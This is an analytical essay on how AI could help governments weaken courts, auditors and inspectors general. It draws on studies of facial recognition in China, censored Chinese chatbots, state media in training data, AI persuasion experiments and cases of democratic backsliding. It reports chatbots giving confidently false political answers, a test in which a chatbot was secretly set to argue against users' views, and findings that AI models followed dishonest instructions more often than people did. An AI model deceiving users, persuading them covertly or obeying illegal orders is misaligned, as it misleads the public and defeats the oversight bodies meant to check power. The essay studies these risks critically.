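Statutes have the most democratic legitimacy, and a president cannot cancel one by changing suppliers. But a president can veto a new one, and Rozenshtein thinks a veto-proof majority for limiting presidential power is very hard to imagine. He also suggests an independent inspector general for AI, with technical staff and access to classified systems. Given the dismissals of inspectors general in January 2025, this inspector would need more protection than a notice requirement with no remedy when a president ignores it.

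People harmed by a decision can also enforce the law themselves, as the humanities groups did. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should let people claim damages when the government violates their rights with executive AI. Such a right would help someone who lost a grant and knew why, but it would do much less for an employee whose messages a system had secretly graded for loyalty.

Developers and suppliers can act faster than courts, and Forethought hopes that leaders will be unable to remove technically enforced terms of service on their own. That hope looks optimistic after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the department didn't need to change Anthropic's terms once it could exclude the company. Suppliers have even less control over models that anyone can download. Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not have stopped DOGE from using Llama.

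Forethought also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised or overly obedient model cannot control everything. This works if a plan needs all the systems to cooperate, as a coup might. But if any one system can carry out the plan alone, having more suppliers gives a leader a better chance of finding a model that will obey.

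## Surveillance and persuasion by AI: what the experiments show

A leader whose AI staff never refuse an order still has to worry about what people outside the government know and believe. Researchers have studied four ways AI can help a government control information: watching people, filtering what they read, persuading them, and shaping the answers chatbots give. The best evidence that AI helps a government keep control comes from studies of cameras and protests in China. AI is very good at changing people's minds in an open conversation, but much worse at doing so covertly.

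| Use of AI | Oversight body affected | How |
|---|---|---|
| Watching people | Inspectors general | Employees stop sending tips if they think software reads their messages. |
| Filtering what they read | Courts | People who never hear of an abuse cannot sue over it. |
| Persuading them | Constitutional courts | Voters approve a referendum, or elect a majority, that weakens the court. |
| Shaping chatbots' answers | National audit offices | Someone who asks about a ministry's spending gets the ministry's account and never hears of the audit. |

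The last column is inferred from how these bodies work. The studies measure protests, opinions and chatbots' answers, but none tracks tips to inspectors or complaints to courts.

### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government prevent unrest. They collected 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and about 28,000 contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies. After unrest in a prefecture (a district usually centred on one city), its security agencies bought more facial recognition and high-resolution cameras in the next quarter.

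Because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. The researchers got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but which no police force controls. From 18 weather measures, and from whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, they predicted how much unrest each prefecture would have. They then checked whether the prediction held equally well in places that had already bought a lot of AI:

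Unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × (weather × AI already bought) + other factors

Weather, unrest and AI are all measured in standard deviations, which show how widely a figure varies. In a prefecture with an average amount of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI than average, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Where the police had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other parts of the local government, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run or more modern cities.

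The estimated reduction of a quarter applies only to unrest that the weather helped to bring about. The basic estimate is barely distinguishable from zero, though it is firmer once the researchers control for local income, population and government revenue. Prefectures chose how much AI to buy, so other things their police did may explain part of the effect. The counts of unrest come from news reports, which China censors, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive events. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

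They also found that within two years of winning a security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49 percent more software, some of it for shops and other commercial customers. It was also three times as likely to start exporting. Governments that could never have developed such systems themselves can therefore buy them.

### What Chinese chatbots leave out

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent.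 No model from outside China refused more than 3 percent of the time.

Some answers were worse than a refusal because they were confidently false, which gave users no sign that something was missing and no reason to look elsewhere. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another, asked about internet censorship, said that the government managed the internet in accordance with the law.

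The models might have learned these gaps from a censored internet without anyone instructing them to refuse. If so, the same model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found a difference between the languages, but it was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The latter gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply less capable. ChatGLM, which refused least, dated from before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves the rules caused the refusals. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones.

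### State media in the training data

A government can also influence chatbots that it has no power to regulate, because they learn from text on the open web. State media are free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, followed this influence from Chinese news articles to chatbots' answers:

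1. They searched a public collection of training text for passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched. This was only 1.64 percent of the total, but about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 percent.
2. They gave commercial models the first half of phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and 10 percent of them word for word, so they had probably seen them in training.
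3. They trained a small American model, Llama 2, on extra state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect.
4. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine people who did not know which answer was which judged the one from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government in 75 percent of pairs. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50 percent, no better than chance.

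Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread around the web, so a developer who blocked official sites would miss most of them. Users might never guess the source either, so Waight and colleagues compare the process to laundering.

The researchers then tested models in the languages of 37 countries, including Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Vietnam, whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less free a country's media were, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government compared with their answers in English. This is only a correlation, and people who write in a country's language may have other reasons to favour its government. Because developers keep their training data secret, the Llama experiment shows that the mechanism can work but not how much it affects any commercial model. The researchers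 got similar results with the newest models available when they published.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that when people asked questions in their national language, chatbots that search the web cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of web traffic. The study covered 16 countries, and this difference did not appear in English. AI systems may be especially exposed to state media in small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of the web text available for training in Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim minority in western China.

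### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people who persuade others for a living or for sport. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders changed participants' opinions, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much more the AI changed them.

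| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, and the best could win £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost, apparently because they wrote too slowly. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters.

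The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation, or 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The number of claims was a better predictor of a conversation's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. Participants were almost unable to tell which partners were making things up. This puts an audit office or a court, which has to get its facts right, at a disadvantage against a government that does not care about accuracy.

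In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give Save the Children about three times as much of their own money as did canvassers who had raised funds for the charity professionally. But among people the researchers reached again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. But instructing the AI to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead, and a later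 correction could undo the increase in belief.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, researchers chose a topic and paid people to discuss it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what would happen if a company secretly set its chatbot to change users' political views. They built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants kept the ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

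The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero, since the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a broader index of three questions, the covert effect was small but narrowly reached statistical significance.

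The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of users in the covert group never saw it mentioned. This was despite the researchers choosing an issue that touches on jobs and money, and adding economic news and suggested topics to the home page. The lack of openings is only part of the explanation, because a passing remark is also much less persuasive than a sustained argument. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

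The comparison between 1 and 21 points also exaggerates the lasting difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, whereas participants in the covert group might have seen their last argument weeks before. Among covert participants who had an opening for an argument in the final 24 hours, the effect on the index was about three times as large as in the whole covert group, but still less than a third of the open conversation's. If open persuasion fades as quickly as it did in the British experiments, most of the 21 points would be gone within a year.

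A smaller test in the same project had a more worrying result. For one week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They had secretly told it to be positive about social media in some cases and balanced in others. The positive version shifted opinions about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. Covert slant can therefore change opinions when people ask about the subject themselves. When someone asks a chatbot in Vietnamese about Vietnam's government, state media may already have slanted the answer. Nobody has yet measured whether such answers change what people think of their government.

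### Does AI make capture harder to undo?

Entrenchment is a change in the distribution of power that is very hard for later elections, courts or protests to reverse. Leaders who captured institutions have lost control of them through leaks, splits among insiders, protests and election defeats. If AI weakened all four, a captured court might stay captured for much longer, but there is direct evidence only for its effect on protest.

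AI could reduce leaks by searching staff messages for the person who talked to a journalist, or by replacing staff who might talk to one. It could also make leaks less believable. A politician filmed taking cash, like the congressman in Montesinos's video, could now call the recording a fake. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in which only 8 percent of Californians were very confident that they could tell real content from fake online. This suggests general doubt about online content, but none of the studies above tested whether AI leads fewer officials to leak or fewer people to believe leaks.

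The nearest thing to evidence on how AI affects splits among a ruler's insiders comes from China, where police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. AI could reduce or increase the danger of such splits, but both possibilities are conjecture. A ruler who needs fewer officers has fewer people who might change sides, though the departments still had plenty of officers, and hiring figures don't measure loyalty. A ruler who relies on AI also becomes more dependent on the engineers who maintain it, and a split among a dozen engineers could do more damage than one among a thousand patrol officers.

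The Chinese results support the claim that AI can suppress protest, at least for local unrest under a government that already controls the police, the courts and most of the media. They may not apply to a national movement. Police can visit each of 300 people whom cameras identify outside a town hall, but they could not arrest 300,000 even if software could name them all. The technology is probably most useful for stopping a protest while it is small, which may be enough to prevent large protests, since they usually grow out of smaller ones.

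The evidence mostly suggests that AI persuasion would not keep a losing government in power. Péter Magyar's party won Hungary's 2026 election with 54 percent of the vote, and a 1-point shift against it would have left it with 53. A chatbot that only some voters use would have moved the total by less. Velez and colleagues point out that such effects could still matter in a close election, though they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. A company could also do more than change its chatbot's instructions, for example by training the model itself to persuade.

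Open persuasion is much stronger than covert persuasion, but the opposition can use it too, so it would favour the government only if the two sides had unequal access to good models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this could happen if richer organisations could afford more capable systems, or if AI companies decided which positions their models can be used to promote. A government that can punish an AI company might well influence that decision. This seems a more realistic way for a government to entrench itself than covert persuasion, but no experiment has tested it.

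A captured court could use fear of AI influence to justify cancelling an election that the ruling party had lost. George and Klaus report that a court annulled the first round of Romania's presidential election in 2024 after a Russian operation that used AI and other digital tools. A court may have good reason to do this if the interference was serious. But if a captured court made the same argument, the ruling party's opponents would find it very hard to prove that AI had not changed the result.

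### Why control may fail

The simplest objection is that AI persuasion has hardly shown up outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to a superhuman persuader, the effects should be visible, and he finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks it may be hard to turn this ability into influence. A campaign first has to get people to talk to its chatbot about politics, and most have other things to do. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. The lack of visible effects so far is reassuring about past elections, but it is weaker evidence about future ones because people are using chatbots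 more and the most persuasive models are new.

People can also compare sources. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models from different regions judge political figures differently, so a user with access to several would notice the disagreement. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, presumably to prevent this sort of comparison. But rival models are less independent than rival newspapers, since they are trained on much of the same web text. An American model trained on Chinese state media may give the same answer as a Chinese model and so appear to confirm it.

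Public distrust offers some protection. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, describe how people in the United States and Britain penalize political outreach both for trying to persuade and for using AI. In the covert experiment, users exposed to persuasion rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company would have to weigh that loss of customers, but a state that backs a chatbot and permits no rivals would not. Distrust is also a poor filter. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. People who distrust everything may also ignore a genuine audit report as readily as propaganda.

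Journalists and auditors can use AI too, although a newspaper can publish what it finds only if the government hasn't closed it. George and Klaus give examples such as Doublethink Lab, whose network uses computational tools to map Chinese propaganda, and a toolkit that Amnesty International developed with technologists. Chatbots are in one respect easier to audit than officials, because anyone can ask them the same question every week, in several languages, and publish how the answers change. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could detect it. Surveillance leaves no such public trace, so auditors would need records that agencies may withhold, as some did from GAO.

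Censorship can also mislead the people who order it. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that in early 2020 Chinese authorities said there was no clear evidence that COVID-19 spread between people, while restricting doctors from sharing evidence that it did, which made the outbreak harder to manage. The article found that DeepSeek repeated official positions on public health, and it warned that models aligned with a state could reproduce this kind of control on a larger scale. An official who relied on such a model would receive the government's own claims as if they were independent advice.

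Surveillance might partly solve this problem for a ruler, since software that scans millions of private messages could reveal complaints that newspapers cannot print. But people who know the government reads their messages will write fewer honest ones. Some scholars cited by Beraja and colleagues think China's central government benefits from press reports of local unrest, because the reports reveal what local officials would rather hide. If facial recognition stops local protests early, the central government may face fewer disturbances but also get less warning of why people are angry.

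## What the cases share and where they differ

China's government added facial recognition and censored chatbots to institutions it already controlled. Leaders in the other six countries had to win control first, and their methods differed widely. The table also includes President Franklin Roosevelt's failed 1937 plan to enlarge the US Supreme Court.

| Case | Body affected | Part of independence lost first | Legal form | Speed | Data or software | What resisted | Reversed? |
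|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1992–2000 | Courts, Congress, television | Protection from removal | Troops and decrees, then secret bribes | Weeks for the courts | Videotapes and receipts | A cable channel, a newspaper, protesters | Largely, from late 2000 |
| Venezuela, 2004 | Highest court, public employees | Appointment and removal | Statute passed by simple majority | Seven months | Database of petition signers | Some justices, a few officials | Not by 2024 |
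| Hungary, 2010–2026 | Constitutional Court, ordinary courts | Appointment | Constitutional amendments and statutes | About three years | Little or none | The Constitutional Court at first, European courts, voters | Partly, since 2026 |
| Poland, since 2015 | Constitutional Tribunal, judicial council | Appointment | Statutes, and refusal to swear in judges or print rulings | About two years | Little or none | Judges, EU courts and fines, voters | Partly, since 2023 |
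| Turkey, since 2014 | Judicial council, courts, civil service | Control of the council's staff | Statute, then emergency decrees | Days for judges, two years for officials | Lists of suspected app users | Constitutional Court in 2014, Strasbourg court | Mostly not |
| China, since 2016 | Judges' discretion | None, as courts were never independent | The court system's own rules | About ten years so far | Software is the main method | Some judges in one city | No |
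| US inspectors general, since 2025 | Inspectors' offices and their council | Notice before removal | Emails that ignored the notice rule | One night | None in the dismissals | Dismissed inspectors, who sued | No |
| US civil service and agencies, since 2025 | Career officials, commissions, appeals board | Protection from removal | Executive orders and a Supreme Court ruling | 17 months | Staff records, a chatbot that sorted grants | Unions, lower courts | Only in single cases |
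| US Supreme Court, 1937 | Supreme Court | None | Bill in Congress | Defeated after 168 days | None | The president's own party | Never took effect |

In every row but the last, a leader or court system got most of what it wanted, at least for a time, so the table is better evidence of how institutions are weakened than of what protects them.

### Patterns that hold

Apart from the tanks and bribes in Peru, nearly every change took a legal form. When leaders broke the law, they often broke procedural rules that carried no penalty, such as the duty to print a ruling or to give Congress 30 days' notice. In *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, the law professor Aziz Huq told Gultasli that democratic erosion in the United States is "proceeding under the cover of law". He also thinks populist leaders have developed their own constitutional theory, so their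 opponents can't assume that appealing to the constitution will settle an argument. Legal form does not prove bad intent, since Hungary's new government also used a constitutional amendment to repair damage from earlier amendments.

Leaders also removed people before they abolished institutions. Venezuela kept its highest court and Hungary its Constitutional Court, each with new members. A captured court is more useful to a leader than no court, because it can approve the government's actions and rule against its opponents. In the United States, 18 months after the dismissals, a House committee voted to abolish the inspectors general's council. Peru is a partial exception, because it had no constitutional tribunal between 1992 and 1996. Warnings that come only when a government closes an oversight body will usually come too late.

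Remedies came late in almost every case. András Baka and Yüksel Yalçınkaya both won at the European Court of Human Rights years after the damage was done, and neither ruling undid it. The clearest exception is the EU court's 2018 order suspending Poland's retirement law, which came before the government had filled the judges' posts, though even an early order works only if the government obeys it.

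### Patterns that do not hold

Leaders do not weaken institutions in a fixed order. *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (Carrier and Carothers, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) compares the first seven months of Trump's second term with events in Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, Hungary, India, Poland and Turkey. Trump stood out for concentrating on the executive branch. Orbán's parliamentary majority already gave him control of the ministries, so he had less need to do this and turned to the courts. In Ecuador, Correa began with the legislature because it was hostile to him. Leaders seem to start with whatever obstructs them most, so anyone using a list of warning signs based on Hungary would have watched the wrong institutions in Washington.

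A leader does not need a large majority to weaken these institutions. Fidesz had two thirds of the seats in Hungary, but PiS had barely half in Poland, and Chávez's coalition used a simple majority to get round a two-thirds rule. Trump's party had narrow majorities in Congress, and he mostly acted without a vote there. The size of a majority matters more when a successor tries to repair the damage. Hungary's new government had enough seats to amend the constitution, while Poland's has too few to override a veto.

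### Roosevelt's plan of 1937

Franklin Roosevelt lost his 1937 clash with the Supreme Court despite having just won re-election by a landslide and having a large Senate majority. Democrats held 76 seats and Republicans 16, according to HistoryNet. Roosevelt also had a real grievance. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Franklin Roosevelt Clashed with the Supreme Court and Lost* reports that in about a year the justices had struck down more significant acts of Congress than at any other time in American history, including the foundations of the New Deal, his programme against the Depression.

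The Constitution does not set the number of justices, and Congress had changed the number several times, as the Supreme Court Historical Society's *FDR & the Court-packing Controversy* (2022) explains. Roosevelt's bill would have added a judge for each one who had reached 70, had served at least ten years and had not retired within six months. The Supreme Court could have grown from nine justices to 15.

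Roosevelt said that elderly judges had fallen behind with their work, but Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes replied that the Court was "fully abreast of its work". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Reorganization of the Federal Judiciary* (1937) gives further reasons to doubt Roosevelt's explanation. Only 25 of the 237 federal judges were over 70, and the courts with the oldest judges had the best records for clearing cases. The number of new judges under the bill would have depended on how many old ones refused to retire, not on the backlog of cases. A president could also have appointed someone a month short of 70, who would then have served ten years before the bill applied to him.

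Seven of the ten senators who signed this report were Democrats. They wrote that the bill "applies force to the judiciary" and would set a dangerous precedent. They also argued that it would let politicians alter the Constitution without the people's consent, by choosing judges who would read it differently. In effect, these Democrats decided that they would not accept a later government using the same power.

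Events then made the bill look less necessary. From late March the Court began to uphold New Deal laws, perhaps partly because two justices feared the plan, though historians disagree about this. In May a conservative justice retired, after Congress had quietly let justices do so on full pay. Roosevelt could have settled for filling that seat, but he pressed on with a milder bill that would have let him add one justice a year.

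Even so, he came close, and his opponents, who acted on principle, may have won by luck. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society, the Senate majority leader, Joe Robinson, had been promised enough votes to pass the bill and was trying to reach two thirds so that opponents could not filibuster it. Robinson died during the debate in July, and senators who had been only loosely committed changed sides. Time's *Requiescat in Committee* reported that the Senate then voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, which killed it.

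Senators could stop Roosevelt's court-packing plan because it needed their votes and he could not dismiss them. He eventually got a friendly court by waiting, and appointed eight justices as seats fell vacant. Most of the steps that weakened American oversight bodies in 2025 and 2026 needed no vote in Congress, so reluctant Republican senators could not stop them by voting against a bill.

### Ratings of whole countries

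A handful of cases cannot show whether erosion is becoming more common. The best-known attempt to measure erosion is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg. Five to ten experts usually rate each feature of a country, mostly on a scale from 0 to 3 or 4, and a statistical model adjusts for raters who are harsher than others. V-Dem combines the ratings into a liberal democracy index from 0 to 1, which covers elections and limits on the executive.

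*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the United States a score of 0.57 for 2025, down 24 percent in a year. A comparable fall took more than four years in Hungary and about a decade in Turkey. The score for how well Congress constrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. This fits the table, which shows that American judges resisted and Congress mostly did not. The ratings of US elections still describe 2024, because V-Dem updates them only in election years.

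Carrier and Carothers compared which institutions each leader targeted, how fast, and how much damage resulted, but they did not calculate scores. They agree that Trump moved unusually fast, but in August 2025 they judged the damage less severe than in most of the other countries, because he had mostly defied or bypassed institutions without rewriting their rules. That judgement is now dated, because in June 2026 his order on 8,000 career officials and the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* changed the rules.

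For *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), Bright Line Watch asked 568 political scientists and 2,750 members of the public to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The political scientists' average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 by April 2025, and had recovered by July 2026 to 60, about the same as the lowest rating of Trump's first term. The public's average was 52.

This rebound doesn't show that oversight bodies have recovered. The overall rating rose even though the survey began 11 days after the *Slaughter* ruling, which at least three quarters of the experts considered a threat to democracy. The rating can rise because experts feel better about something else, even as officials lose protection. Only 3 percent of the experts thought the country had both free and fair elections and strong checks on those in power. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the rating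 to fall to 51 by the end of 2026.

### Are the experts too gloomy?

All these assessments rest on expert judgement, and some researchers think the experts have become too pessimistic. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng used measures that require little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and leaders evade term limits. They found little sign of global decline over the past decade, although more journalists were in prison than in the early 2000s. They suspect constant news about dying democracies has made raters harsher. V-Dem's model can correct for one harsh rater, but it assumes each rater's standards stay the same over time, so it could miss a general shift.

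Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested this idea on 334 of V-Dem's own experts. They asked about half of them, chosen at random, to consider the worldwide trend in democracy before rating the trend in the country they knew best. The others answered in the opposite order. As a comparison, everyone also rated the trend in that country's restaurants. On a scale from 0 (much worse) to 1 (much better), the results were:

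| | Asked about the world first | Asked about their country first |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy in their country | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Restaurants in their country | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Only the difference for restaurants was statistically significant. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that global pessimism is unlikely to be driving the ratings. But the experiment's margin of error for democracy leaves room for an effect as large as the one on restaurants. Answering one question first is also likely to make people much less pessimistic than years of news would. The researchers also work with V-Dem.

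The experiment also does not address political bias. *The Myth of Measuring Democracy*, in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, objects that most of V-Dem's raters are liberal academics. It points out that the American score for respecting the constitution fell sharply only after Trump's election, whereas many conservatives date the decline to Barack Obama's executive orders.

The dispute matters less for claims about oversight bodies than for claims about democracy worldwide. Little and Meng use measures that mostly concern elections, and they accept that Hungary and Venezuela backslid. Anyone can also count the judges Turkey suspended or the inspectors general Trump dismissed without expert ratings. The ratings are weaker evidence on whether democracy is declining worldwide, or whether American democracy really improved when its score rose from 57 to 60 in a few months.

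### How often countries recover

Democratic decline is often reversed, but recovery often does not last. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) used V-Dem's ratings to find every substantial decline between 1900 and 2022 and check whether a substantial improvement followed within five years of the decline's end. One did in 48 percent of all cases, and in 70 percent of those from the last 30 years. The turnaround came on average about five years after the decline began, and 93 percent of the countries that turned around returned to about their old level of democracy or higher.

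Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, object that about half of the recoveries to a country's old level began and ended without democracy. Among countries that returned to democracy after 1994, nearly 90 percent failed to hold their new level for five years. Only Mali and Malawi held it that long, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. Before 1994, about four in five such recoveries lasted. Each period had only about 20, so a few countries could change the percentages substantially, but the drop is very large.

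Two of Bianchi and colleagues' explanations concern oversight bodies directly. Leaders leave behind laws and appointees that their successors cannot quickly remove by legal means, as in Poland. Successors who inherit enlarged powers are also tempted to keep them. Zambia's opposition won power in 2021 promising to restore democracy, but by 2025 V-Dem again classed the country as an autocracy, though a borderline one. The researchers also blame increased polarisation and foreign propaganda.

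Counting collapses and recoveries also misses a lot of damage. Kaufman (2025) notes that democracies seldom collapse, and that many more backslide without collapsing. A country can therefore remain a democracy for years with a captured court.

Public administrations may recover more often than high courts. According to the V-Dem report, 12 of the 18 countries that were becoming more democratic in 2025 had a markedly more impartial public administration than when their improvement began, but only eight had a more independent high court. One likely reason is that a new government runs the ministries from its first day, whereas judges stay until their terms end. Some of the high courts may also have needed less improvement.

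Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* summarises research on eight recent reversals of democratic decline. It points to limits on the executive, mass protest, a change of government, an opposition united with civil society, and international support. International courts have ruled against Turkey many times since 2016, but the country has had no change of government, which suggests that such rulings can do little by themselves.

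### Which parts of independence AI threatens most

AI threatens some parts of independence more than others. The ranking below is based on how much AI adds to what a leader could already do with loyal staff, lawyers and ordinary databases. The ranking is a judgement, because no study has measured AI's added effect directly.

| Rank | Part of independence | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to records | Auditors could not establish what DOGE's teams were able to see at several agencies. | Staff who think AI reads their messages will stop sending tips, and AI that replaces them may never send any. |
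| 2 | Obedience | In experiments, AI models followed dishonest instructions more often than people did. | Agencies could carry out illegal orders without needing officials who might refuse, and finish before a court acts. |
| 3 | Appointment and removal | Officials used databases to choose whom to dismiss in Venezuela and Turkey. | AI could guess the loyalty of people who had never signed or joined anything. |
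| 4 | Publication | Chatbots repeat state media, and Chinese ones often refuse political questions. | People may never hear about an audit that is freely available online. |
| 5 | Money and staff | The White House withheld the inspectors' council's funds without needing AI. | Governments could use AI as a reason to cut auditors' staff, but it could also help a small office do more. |
| 6 | Legal powers | Chinese judges kept their formal powers while software discouraged them from using their discretion. | AI adds little, because changing these powers still takes a vote, a decree or a ruling. |

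Access to records comes first because no leader could hire enough people to read every employee's messages. But the best evidence so far is about agencies withholding records from auditors rather than AI reading staff messages.

Obedience ranks second only because governments have been slow to let AI act on its own. It would rank first if agencies let AI cancel grants or order deportations without an official's approval, unless the AI reliably refused illegal orders.

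AI adds little when there are only a few people to remove, since a president can dismiss 17 inspectors general by email. It would matter much more in a purge of thousands, where someone has to decide whom to dismiss. Huq said in the same interview that AI is currently "concentrating power rather than leveling the playing field". His description fits the top half of the table better than the bottom half, where AI could also help an understaffed auditor.
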